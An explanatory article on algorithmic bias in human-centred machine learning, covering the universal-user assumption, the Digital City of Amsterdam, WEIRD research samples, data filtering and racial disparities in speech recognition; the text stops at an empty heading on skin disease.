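# Algorithmic bias in human-centred machine learning: how data practices and the assumption of a universal user disadvantage minority groups

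## What is human-centred machine learning, and why is it accused of bias?

Human-centred machine learning is an approach to building computer systems that learn from data, in which developers give people's needs, values and circumstances as much attention as technical performance. It draws on artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Researchers have applied it to problems as different as detecting abusive posts and predicting mental illness. Critics argue that developers too often design these systems around members of the majority or a privileged group, leaving other people with systems designed for someone else. The result is usually called algorithmic bias, a systematic pattern in which a computer system gives some groups worse results than others without good reason.

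### How a model learns from examples

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples, and an algorithm searches for a rule, called the model, that fits them. Each example has a set of measured features and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019), in *Who is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, quote a study in which researchers turned each of 459 social media posts into a row of 93 numbers plus one label. The model learned only from those rows.

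During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible across all the examples. The trained model can then compute a label for a new, unlabelled post, which is called prediction.

This procedure does not guarantee that the examples resemble the people the model will later be used on, or that the labels are correct. The calculation uses only the features of a person that somebody chose to measure. And "as closely as possible" usually means on average, over whoever happens to be in the data.

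### Joining design to machine learning

Human-centred design predates the current interest in AI and extends well beyond it. The international standard ISO 9241-210 (2019) defines it as a way of developing interactive systems that "aims to make systems usable and useful" by focusing on users and their needs and by drawing on ergonomics and usability research. In practice, designers watch people work, build a rough version, let users try it, and revise it.

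In the 2023 article *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor traces the idea of human-centred computing to the 1970s, when some engineers used the phrase "human-oriented design" to distinguish their work from purely technical projects. Machine learning researchers took up the idea later. According to *A Human-Centered Approach* (2019), Fails and Olsen introduced interactive machine learning in 2003. In this method, a person trains a model over repeated rounds by reviewing and correcting its errors. Workshops on human-centred machine learning followed at major human-computer interaction venues in 2016 and 2019.

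Chancellor defines human-centred machine learning as a set of practices, from building systems to criticising them, that give human and social concerns as much weight as technical novelty. Chancellor also acknowledges that there are no unifying guidelines on what "human-centered" means. Some researchers associate the term with values such as fairness, others with methods such as interviews, and others with fields of application such as health. Later work has mostly added to these meanings rather than settling on one. For example, *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) identifies 26 attributes of human-centredness, including empathy, trust and autonomy.

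Much of this work assumes that if a team follows a human-centred process in design and evaluation, "the ML that is designed is inherently human-centered". Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025), in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, call this the field's overarching claim, quoting Tara Capel and Margot Brereton's 2023 map of research on human-centred AI. Capel and Brereton were surveying the field, so they may be describing its assumption rather than stating their own view. Zhu and colleagues also cite the map's finding that machine-learning projects regularly borrow traditional methods, such as testing a product on its end users, but rarely use newer ones, such as speculative design, in which designers use imagined futures to question what they should build, if anything.

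The word "inherently" makes the claim too strong, because a design process considers the people the team thinks of as users, who can be a small share of those a machine learning system affects. Chancellor gives the example of face recognition at airport security. The obvious users are the traveller whose face the camera reads and the customs officer who checks the result. But the camera may also pick up somebody in the background, other people's photographs were used as training data (perhaps without their consent), and some travellers refuse to use the technology. Even faultless usability sessions with the obvious users could teach the team nothing about these other people.

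Zhu and colleagues argue that human-centred machine learning often presupposes a "superficial universalism", in which talk of "humans" in general conceals an established norm and biased results disadvantage less privileged groups. This assumption is called the universal user, a single picture of a user, stated or not, that stands for everybody. Zhu and colleagues rely on earlier critical work for the link to biased results. Their own evidence is three case studies of well-being apps whose models are built on assumptions such as users having regular bodies.

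Few people seem willing to defend the strong form of the claim. Chancellor and colleagues, who work in the field and are sympathetic to it, say that following their own guidelines does not guarantee that a project is human-centred. This leaves open how serious the problem is, and critics disagree over whether the solution is to involve more kinds of people or to stop designing for a universal user.

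### Subject and object in 55 papers

The most detailed study of who the "human" is in this research covers one area, the prediction of mental illness from social media. Chancellor and colleagues searched 41 journals and conferences for work published between 2008 and 2017 and found 4,420 candidate manuscripts. After screening these and checking reference lists, they had 55 papers that used machine learning to predict the mental health of individuals. Two of the study's three authors had work among the 55. The lead author read every paper closely and noted, sentence by sentence, the words it used for the people whose data it analysed.

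There were 164 such terms, which the team sorted into five vocabularies: clinical, social media, scientific, data and machine learning, and personal. All 55 papers referred to the people studied as "users" and 47 as "people" or a "person", but 31 also called them "data" and 25 a "sample". Forty-six papers mixed four or five of the vocabularies, sometimes within a sentence. In introductions and discussions, where researchers explain whom their work will help, they tended to write about individuals and sufferers. In the technical sections they called the same people positives and negatives, and one paper described "harvesting" their posts. Chancellor and colleagues call this a paradox because the person is both the subject of the research, whose needs justify it, and its object, a data point for the algorithm to sort. They do not think the researchers meant harm, but they warn that the habit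 risks dehumanising a vulnerable group.

The wording matters because it hid problems with the data. Seventeen papers referred to "patients", though no study in the collection had recruited anyone through a clinic, and the few that had verified a diagnosis or a date of treatment did not use the word. Many papers drew random users from the same site and called them healthy "controls", mostly without checking. Mental disorders are common enough that some of those controls must have had the condition in question and been mislabelled. One paper used membership of an online community about suicide as its measure of suicidal thinking, although people join such communities for many reasons. An analysis of wording cannot show that anybody came to harm, however, and a statistician can write "positive class" and still treat people decently.

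Some papers on eating disorders also treated women as the norm. One paper on recovery from anorexia referred to its subjects as "she" throughout, and another built its comparison group from "females", on the grounds that eating disorders develop mostly in young women. About a third of people with eating disorders are male, according to the figure Chancellor and colleagues cite.

Later work tested several of these shortcuts. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, describes an experiment with three kinds of stand-in label, including people's public statements that they had a disorder. Models trained on these labels did well on similar data but poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis. In this experiment, the gap between the person and the data point measurably worsened the models' performance for patients in general. However, neither the 55-paper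 study nor this experiment, as De Choudhury reports it, compares results for different groups of patients, which would be necessary to support a charge of algorithmic bias.

### How an average hides a group

The simplest measure for such a comparison is the error rate, the share of cases that a system gets wrong. When the answer is yes or no, an error is either a false positive, a "yes" that should have been "no", or a false negative, a "no" that should have been "yes". De Choudhury describes a model that forecasts psychotic relapse from Facebook archives that patients volunteered. It detected 79% of relapses 30 days ahead and missed the other 21%, which are false negatives. It correctly classified 71% of healthy periods and raised false alarms in the other 29%. About one in three of its alarms was false. A missed relapse may leave someone without help, while a false alarm may lead to an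 unnecessary intervention, so two groups with the same overall error rate can fare very differently if one of them gets most of the misses.

The overall error rate can also mislead in a simpler way, by hiding a high error rate among a minority. If 100 of a system's 1,000 users belong to a minority, and the system errs on 2% of the majority and 20% of the minority, its overall error rate is only 3.8%.

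| Group | Users | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Minority | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.8% | 38 |

The developer can truthfully report that the system is 96.2% accurate. Yet 20 of its 38 errors (53%) affect minority users, who make up a tenth of all users. A minority user is therefore ten times as likely as a majority user to experience an error.

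The overall error rate is a weighted average. If *m* is the minority's share of users, it equals (1 − *m*) times the majority's error rate plus *m* times the minority's, so the errors of a smaller group affect it less. With 10 minority users in 1,000 and the same two error rates, accuracy rises to 97.8%, although the system has improved for nobody. The average also doesn't show who benefits from an improvement. With 100 minority users in 1,000, cutting the majority's rate from 2% to 1% removes nine errors, and so does cutting the minority's from 20% to 11%. A team that watches only the overall error rate has no reason to prefer the second, and will probably do whichever is cheaper.

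Reporting results separately for each group (disaggregation) exposes the problem if the right groups are chosen. Intersectional groups, such as Black women or women over 45, are defined by two or more attributes. Suppose a system errs on 15% of women over 45 and 15% of younger men, but on only 5% of younger women and 5% of men over 45, with equal numbers in each group. The error rate is then 10% for women, for men, for people over 45 and for younger people. An auditor who checks sex and age separately will find no disparity, even though women over 45 encounter three times as many errors as younger women. Checking every combination of attributes would reveal this gap, but each further split leaves fewer people in each group, and a rate calculated from only a handful of people is too noisy to be reliable.

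### Three kinds of harm

Error rates capture one kind of harm well, in which a system works less reliably for some people than for others. Chancellor and colleagues mention language-analysis software that works poorly on text by women and minorities. The harm can be as small as having to repeat oneself to a machine or as serious as a missed diagnosis, and it can occur even when the system makes no decision about anyone.

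Unfair allocation occurs when people use a model's output to distribute something of value, such as a job, a loan or a place in a treatment programme, and one group gets less of it without good reason. Poor model performance often causes this, but an accurate model can too. For example, an employer might train a model on the decisions of past managers who turned down qualified women. If the model reproduces those decisions perfectly, its error rate is zero for both women and men, because the qualified women are labelled "reject" in the data. Detecting the harm requires comparing who gets hired and examining whether the past decisions were sound.

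The remaining kind is harder to quantify. Some people cannot be represented in the system at all because none of its categories is correct for them. Chancellor and colleagues cite automatic gender recognition, which erases non-binary people by inferring gender. If the only possible outputs are "man" and "woman", every output for a non-binary person is wrong, and more photographs of non-binary people will not help unless the labels change. An audit may also miss these errors if the test data use the same two labels, because the auditor will have assigned one of them to each non-binary person and may score the software as correct.

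When mental health researchers sort people into "suffering" and "not suffering", they lose information about how severe an illness is and about the combinations of illnesses that many patients have. Chancellor admits in a 2023 article to having treated diagnosis as one of two states, with no room for relapse, recovery or the transition between them, because this made the problem easier to solve.

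## How does a system designed for everybody come to fit only some people?

Before a team collects data or chooses categories, its members already have some idea of who will use the system. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich called this idea a user representation. Some representations are explicit, based on surveys or product tests. Others are implicit. Nobody writes down who the user is, but every decision about a menu or a manual suits some people better than others. Together these decisions give the product what Akrich called a script, which is the set of abilities, actions and responsibilities it requires of its users. A ticket machine with small print and a short time limit has a script for people who see well and read fast, even if the railway intended it for everyone.

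Many implicit representations of users come from what Akrich called the I-methodology, in which designers take their own tastes and skills as typical of the future user. This takes little effort and works well enough when designers resemble the users, as when programmers write tools for other programmers, but it works poorly when a system is meant for everybody.

### Amsterdam's Digital City

De Digitale Stad, the Digital City, opened on 15 January 1994 as a ten-week experiment around the local elections that March. It offered free e-mail and Internet access through a text menu arranged like a town. Residents read their mail at the "post office" and reached the rest of the Internet through the "central station". Marleen Stikker started the project at a political and cultural centre in Amsterdam and built it with volunteers and a group of hackers, with a subsidy from the city council. The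 project proposal promised access so easy that "computer illiterates can participate too". For people without a computer or modem, the organisers installed public terminals, including one in an old people's home. Within a week the city had more than 3,500 residents.

In April a survey found that the Digital City's residents were mostly young and highly educated, and that only 9% were women. To find out why, Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn (1999) interviewed five people involved in the project and read its documents. Their paper, *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, attributes the imbalance to a series of design choices, most of which look reasonable individually.

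The team started with FreePort, a simple menu program from American community networks. But Stikker did not want to offer an "amputated" Internet, so the main programmer, Félipe Rodriguez, added about six more software packages. As a result, the same key did different things in different packages. The designers translated most of the software into Dutch but ran out of time to change the command keys.

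They also expected people to learn by trial and error, because they had learned that way themselves. "You have to keep things exciting; discovering is important," Rodriguez told the researchers. Rommes and colleagues cite earlier work by Sherry Turkle, who found this style of learning more often among boys than girls. Joost Flint, who wrote the manual, said he learned the system himself and then wrote it down, which is a clear example of the I-methodology. He assured readers that the basics were easy for "anyone who has worked with a computer before". This narrowed the intended users from everybody to people with computer experience, a group that included more men than women in the Netherlands.

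Some of the designers were women. Stikker led the project, and the planning group had four women and about fifteen men, although men did most of the programming. The designers shared a fascination with the technology, an attitude that Rommes and colleagues call masculine whichever sex holds it. Some of the researchers' reasoning is loose. For instance, they count the political discussions as a feature that favoured men because more men than women were active in Dutch politics.

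### What else could explain the 9%

The interviews, held four years later, are good evidence of how the designers made their choices but much weaker evidence that those choices kept women away, since nobody ran the same city with a simpler interface. Men owned most of the computers, and connecting from home required a modem that even the designers found hard to install, so most people who might have joined were men regardless of the interface. Separating the effect of the design from the effect of ownership would require knowing what share of Dutch modem owners were women, which Rommes and colleagues do not report. If that share was also about 9%, the interface may have made no difference.

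Other evidence is mixed. A third of the residents had little or no experience of computer networks, so beginners could evidently use the system. Rommes reports in *Gendered User-Representations* that women in the survey rated the first interface as more user-friendly than men did. This seems to be evidence against blaming the interface, but a survey of residents leaves out anyone who tried the system and gave up. The public terminals should have helped people without a computer, yet the designers had the impression that the typical terminal user was a man of about twenty.

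A second Dutch project weakens the ownership explanation a little. New Topia, a corporate entertainment service, ran on a television and a telephone line, so users didn't need a computer, and its makers also wanted it to appeal to everybody. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Configuring the User as Everybody*, a 2004 paper that compares the two projects, New Topia attracted mainly young single men without computers. Its designers, like the Digital City's, were mostly men who did little testing before the launch. Design probably did contribute to the Digital City's 9%, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

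The organisers' decisions after the survey are more damning, though they cannot explain a figure from April. The organisers judged the city a success by its number of users and paid little attention to who those users were. In October they introduced a graphical interface that needed a colour monitor and a fast modem, although the women in the city generally had older machines and slower connections than the men. A text version remained for older machines, but its own designers found it annoying to navigate. Residents could influence the new design only if they did the programming themselves, and the four who joined the team were all male hackers. The policy-makers refused residents a formal say, partly because they hoped to attract a different kind of person, but Rommes points out that they never consulted the people they hoped to attract.

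### What a small usability test misses

Designers usually guard against the I-methodology with a usability test, in which they watch a few people use the product. The Digital City's organisers ran no formal tests, though a small one might not have helped much.

If a group makes up a share *p* of users, and a team picks *n* users at random, the chance of picking nobody from the group is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 9% women, eight residents picked at random would have included no women 47% of the time. For a group that makes up 5% of users, the chance is 66% with eight participants and 36% with twenty. The team needs 59 participants to bring that chance below 5%.

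Including one member of the group in the test is not enough either, because that person may not run into the problem. If a fault affects half of the group and nobody else, the chance of missing it is (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ.

| Participants | Chance of including nobody from a 5% group | Chance of missing a fault that affects half the group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 82% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 59 | 5% | 22% |

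A test with eight random participants would miss a fault that affects half of the other 95% of users only 0.6% of the time. A team that tests carefully and fixes every fault it finds will therefore repair the majority's problems almost at once but leave most of the minority's in place, even if nobody is prejudiced.

A team can avoid having too few participants from a minority group by recruiting them deliberately, but only if it has already thought of that group, which depends on whom it imagines as a user. Convenience sampling can make the shortage worse. If a team recruits students on its own campus, a group that is rare there may have almost no chance of appearing in the sample, however many people take part.

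### Who takes part in user research

Researchers mostly recruit participants close to home. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) reviewed all 3,269 papers published between 2016 and 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label that Joseph Henrich and colleagues coined in 2010 for the societies that supply most participants in psychology. Of the 2,768 CHI papers that studied people, only 1,076 named the participants' country or gave enough information to infer it. These papers contained 1,507 national samples, of which 73% were from Western countries, home to less than 12% of the world's population. In 81% of the papers, participants came from a country where at least one author worked, and 102 of the world's 195 countries did not appear. However, the non-Western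 share of samples rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020.

Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, applied the same method to FAccT, the main conference on fairness in AI. They found a higher share of Western-only papers than at CHI, and 63% of the papers they analysed drew on people in the United States alone. But 90 of the 128 papers used only ready-made datasets, such as a file on 1,000 German borrowers that appears in 13 of them. The result therefore reflects the reuse of datasets with existing gaps at least as much as researchers' choice of people to interview.

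Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, examined 206 user studies of explainable AI systems, which give people reasons for their outputs. Septiandri and colleagues also counted the CHI data again by paper, so the three fields can be compared.

| Field and period | Papers examined | Papers with usable country data | Western participants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHI, 2016–2020 (Septiandri and colleagues' recount) | 3,269 | 1,076 | 76% |
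| FAccT, 2018–2022 (Septiandri and colleagues) | 416 | 128 | 84% |
| Explainable-AI user studies, 2012–2022 (Peters and Carman) | 206 | 107 | 81% |

Research on robots has a similar skew: *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) counted 203 Western study locations and 69 elsewhere.

These percentages apply only to papers that disclose a country, and most CHI papers do not. Linxen and colleagues consider their 73% conservative, since authors rarely name the country when readers can assume it is the United States. Country is also a crude measure, because it doesn't show whether a study in Chicago included poor, old or disabled people, and a sample from Nairobi may consist entirely of graduates. Among the CHI papers that described education in enough detail, about 70% of participants were at university or had finished a degree.

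No comparable count seems to exist for CHI after 2020, and the conference has grown a lot since then. ACM's *Papers Chairs' Welcome* (2026) reports 1,702 accepted papers that year, more than half the total for the five years that Linxen and colleagues covered. Recent reviews of narrower fields suggest that reporting is still incomplete. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies, of which only 56 reported participants' gender and 61 omitted their age. Women were the majority in 26 of those 56, so an imbalance like the Digital City's does not seem to be the norm. But 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants. On average, a random sample of that size would include fewer than five people from a group that makes up 5% of the population, far too few to analyse separately.

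Research participants come from several regions, but even a study that recruits widely can rely heavily on a few countries. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in humanlike machines, lists 16 studies with participants in the US, 15 in Europe and 12 in Asia. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, had 530 participants born in 52 countries, but 47% of them lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

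### Whether the findings transfer

This evidence shows that researchers mostly did not check whether findings from Western participants hold elsewhere, not that the findings fail there. Linxen and colleagues say that a Western sample is questionable only when a paper presents its findings as general and they may not be. Peters and Carman therefore looked at the conclusions as well as the samples. Of the 107 studies with a known country, 75 (70%) made at least one unrestricted claim, such as that "users" prefer something, and 63 of those 75 had tested only Western participants. This measure is strict, since one loosely worded sentence is enough to misclassify a careful paper. It is harder to excuse that 94% of all 206 papers gave no sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences.

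Such differences may matter for explanations. In psychological experiments, Americans tended to explain a person's actions by beliefs or character, while participants in countries such as India, Korea and China put more weight on roles, norms and circumstances. Asked why a nurse helped a patient, an American might mention the nurse's kindness and an Indian participant the nurse's duty. Most explainable-AI systems follow the American pattern, with messages about what the program "thinks" or how confident it is. Peters and Carman suspect that many people elsewhere would find these unsatisfying. They acknowledge that there isn't enough data to settle the matter, since none of the 206 studies had compared the two styles, and that generalising across cultures is not necessarily a mistake.

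In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) directly tested across countries whether making a chatbot more humanlike changes how people treat it. They note that theories about this come largely from Western populations. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with the same model in their own languages and rate it from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

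They then gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike had a human name, a chattier tone, uneven response times and a warmer manner. Over the whole sample, it scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness than the plainest version. The increase was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, a weaker result than the reliable increase in every country claimed in the abstract. In a game with real stakes, people entrusted no more to the humanlike version than to the plain one, contrary to the theories' predictions. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike version, whereas Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked humanlike but kept a factual tone.

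The country results are tentative because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had only about 100 people per version in each country, and they call these comparisons exploratory. An effect can also be statistically significant in one country but not in another even when its true size is the same in both. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that a result from one country will hold in another, and it shows that researchers can test that assumption at a manageable cost.

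Some researchers now use language models in place of participants, which *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) describes as a novel research method. However, simulated users are not guaranteed to resemble the people they replace. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who had to complete tasks by chatting with an AI agent, and concluded that the simulations were unreliable proxies. The study's own sample was also narrow, since all participants were proficient in English and all those outside the United States were between 18 and 34.

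## How do gaps in data collection become worse results for small groups?

A usability test misses a minority's problems when too few of its members take part, but a learning algorithm can fail a minority even when its members are in the data, because it fits everyone's examples together. The algorithm searches for the settings with the lowest average loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers. Like the overall error rate, this average weights each group by its share of the data, so a group with a tenth of the data gets a tenth of the weight.

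### Fitting one model to two groups

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, θ. The best value for the majority is 0, the best value for the minority is 1, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. If the majority supplies 90% of the data, the algorithm minimises

0.9 × θ² + 0.1 × (θ − 1)²

The slope of this expression is 1.8θ + 0.2(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.1. At this value, the majority's loss is 0.1² = 0.01 and the minority's is 0.9² = 0.81, or 81 times as much. The algorithm has minimised the average loss, as the developer asked. Setting θ to 0.5 would give both groups a loss of 0.25 but raise the average from 0.09 to 0.25.

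In this example θ always equals the minority's share of the dataset, so adding a million examples in the same proportions would leave it at 0.1. The minority's share of the dataset may be smaller than its share of users. If the minority makes up 10% of users but only 2% of the data, θ falls to 0.02 and the minority's loss rises to 0.96. The average loss across users rises only from 0.090 to 0.096, which a developer could easily overlook. If the loss were plain distance instead of squared distance, θ would be 0, and the minority would have no influence until it supplied half of the data.

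A second adjustable number would remove the conflict, because the model could then use 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Large models have billions of such numbers, and a speech recogniser can in principle learn two pronunciations of the same word. But it still has to learn the rarer one from fewer examples. The variance of an average is σ²/*n*, where σ² measures how much individuals differ and *n* is the number of examples, so an estimate from 100 people has nine times the variance of one from 900.

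### Bias, variance and noise

Whether more data would help a group depends on what causes its errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the error that arises because the same algorithm makes different predictions when trained on different datasets of the same size. Bias, a statistical term narrower than "algorithmic bias", is the error of the typical prediction across those datasets compared with the best prediction possible from the available features. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction, because the features do not fully determine the answer.

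For groups 0 and 1, the gap in expected error is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N, B and V stand for noise, bias and variance.

| Main difference between the groups | Typical cause | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups, as with the single θ | A more flexible model |
| Variance | One group has few examples, or its members differ more | More examples, especially from that group |
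| Noise | The features predict the outcome less well for one group | Measuring something new about people |

Chen and colleagues used census records of 32,561 people to train a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. To estimate the effect of more data, they trained it on samples of increasing size and extrapolated from the results. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 records narrowed the gap between the miss rates for women and men by 40%. But they estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited records of the same kind.

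Much of the problem was among managers and executives. In that group, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, a far larger difference than in other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, recording jobs in more detail would help more than adding more people to the dataset.

A group that makes up a small share of the data does not always get worse results. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from notes on 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. The method also treats the recorded labels as correct, so it does not account for any prejudice in them.

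### How people go missing

People without access to a service cannot appear in its data, and people who give up on it because it works badly for them stop supplying any. Web text has the same gap on a larger scale. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents that developers have used to train language models. In their sample, servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. A website's server may be in a different country from its author, so these figures are only a rough guide to who wrote the text.

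Other people are missing from datasets because developers collect data where it is easy to get. The intensive-care notes all came from one hospital, which had written them for its own purposes. They leave out anyone who was treated elsewhere or never treated at all.

Even when people reach the collection site, a form may fail to record their group. If it does not list somebody's group, that person must leave the question blank or choose "Other". In the intensive-care data, "Other" covered 14.8% of patients and had the highest error of the five ethnic groups. This may be because the category combines people who have little in common, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. A missing field can also make a gap in the data hard to detect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that only 2.1% of images in the skin datasets that researchers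 checked had a skin-type label. Without labels, a developer cannot easily count how many images show dark skin.

Some groups have the opposite problem, because public agencies record them too often. Child-protection staff may be able to see a record of a family's drug treatment if a public programme provided it, but not if the family paid a private clinic. Police data can be skewed in the same way. Suppose 500 people commit an offence in each of two equally large districts, and police catch 40% in the heavily patrolled district but 10% in the other. The records will contain 200 offenders from the first district and 50 from the second. A model trained on these records will rate residents of the first district as four times as risky, and adding more years of the same records will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

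### Text that filters remove

Developers of language models filter web text to remove spam, pornography and repeated boilerplate. The makers of the C4 dataset deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the dataset with and without this step, using software that estimates a text's dialect from its vocabulary. The filter removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Many of the deleted pages were harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% fell into clusters of mainly sexual material, and other clusters covered medicine, science and law.

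But the word list explains only a small part of the shortage. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted documents in African American Language (their name for the same variety of English) in 12 training collections. In C4, its share was already only 0.11% before the word list was applied, and about 0.08% afterwards. In the other collections, the share ranged from 0.0009% to 0.18%, with the lowest in a collection restricted to educational pages. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White mainstream English. But they suspect that the choice of sources matters more, because transcripts of everyday conversation are rare online.

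All these counts depend on the dialect software, which its developers built from tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to read some of the C4 texts that the software had selected. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the software had rated 50–60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The removal rate of 42% therefore describes a mixture of real dialect and other material. The readers also judged that 51% of the texts with dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect, which would count as representation in a tally of documents.

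Other filters score text by how closely it resembles writing that developers consider good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter compares a text with Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and found higher scores for larger schools and for schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas. Each effect was small: a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

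The filter's scores also tracked other kinds of quality poorly. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored similarly, and the topic of an English-exam essay predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Neither Gururangan and colleagues nor Dodge and colleagues trained one model with the missing text and another without it, so their work shows whose writing is removed but not how much worse the resulting models perform.

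### Speech recognition for Black Americans

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) compared how accurately the speech recognition systems that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft offered at the time transcribed Black and White speakers. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers from three places in the eastern United States and 42 White speakers from two places in California. From these they took 2,141 short clips per group, matched by the speaker's age and sex and by clip length. They measured the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words a system substitutes, deletes and inserts, and *N* is the number of words spoken.

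The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. It was highest for Black men, at 41%. The systems got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the White speakers' clips.

Koenecke and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap and found that nearly all the words each group used were in the systems' vocabularies, so missing words could not explain it. They also found 206 pairs of identical short phrases, each pair spoken by a Black and a White speaker of the same sex and similar age.

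| System (2020) | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Since the words were identical, the difference must come from the sound of the recordings. Koenecke and colleagues say the "likely cause" is too little training audio from Black speakers, but they did not test this.

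Differences in the recordings could also explain the gap. The interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, which had the highest error rates, were recorded on cassette in 2004, whereas the other sites used digital equipment. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) found that recording practices in this collection of Black speakers differed by site and significantly affected accuracy. It also confirmed that recognisers do worse on African American English, so the recordings probably account for only part of the gap. Region could matter too, because all the White speakers were Californian. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by comparing four ethnic groups within the Pacific Northwest. It linked differences in error rates to how speakers pronounce vowels, such as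 whether they pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike.

The gap persists in newer systems. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The system that did best for them, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, made errors on 8.5% of their words but only 2.8% of White speakers' words. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had a smaller gap, with error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, it was less accurate than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B for Black speakers. These error rates are far below those of 2020, but read sentences are easier to transcribe than conversation.

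Speech recognition error rates remain high for conversational African American English. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports rates between 28.5% and 56.4% for five recognisers. The smallest recogniser, a version of Whisper, did best, and its training data were much larger and more varied. A recogniser trained on a larger part of one speech collection had an error rate only 1.1 points lower than its counterpart trained on a smaller part. These results fit the idea that variety matters more than quantity, although the recognisers also differ in design.

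Better evidence comes from studies that added the missing speech to an existing system. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), further training on selected recordings cut the relative disparity by 38.9%. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) also narrowed a gap between Black and White tutors this way, but could not close it. A shortage of data therefore seems to be a cause of the gap, though perhaps not the only one. The 2025 study also shows how transcription errors can affect a person's evaluation. Software scored Black tutors' teaching talk higher than White tutors' when it assessed human transcripts, but not when it assessed automatic ones.

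Ever larger systems may not solve the problem on their own. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on second-language and British Isles accents, rather than Black American speech. The gap between a standard accent and the accent with the highest error rate shrank significantly over time in only two of eight datasets. In one dataset, the error rate for a minority accent rose by 65 percentage points from one system to the next. The later system, from Meta, was built to cover many more languages, so the series doesn't reflect steady work on a single goal. But developers may not notice such a setback, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports considered a range of accents.

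### Skin disease on darker skin

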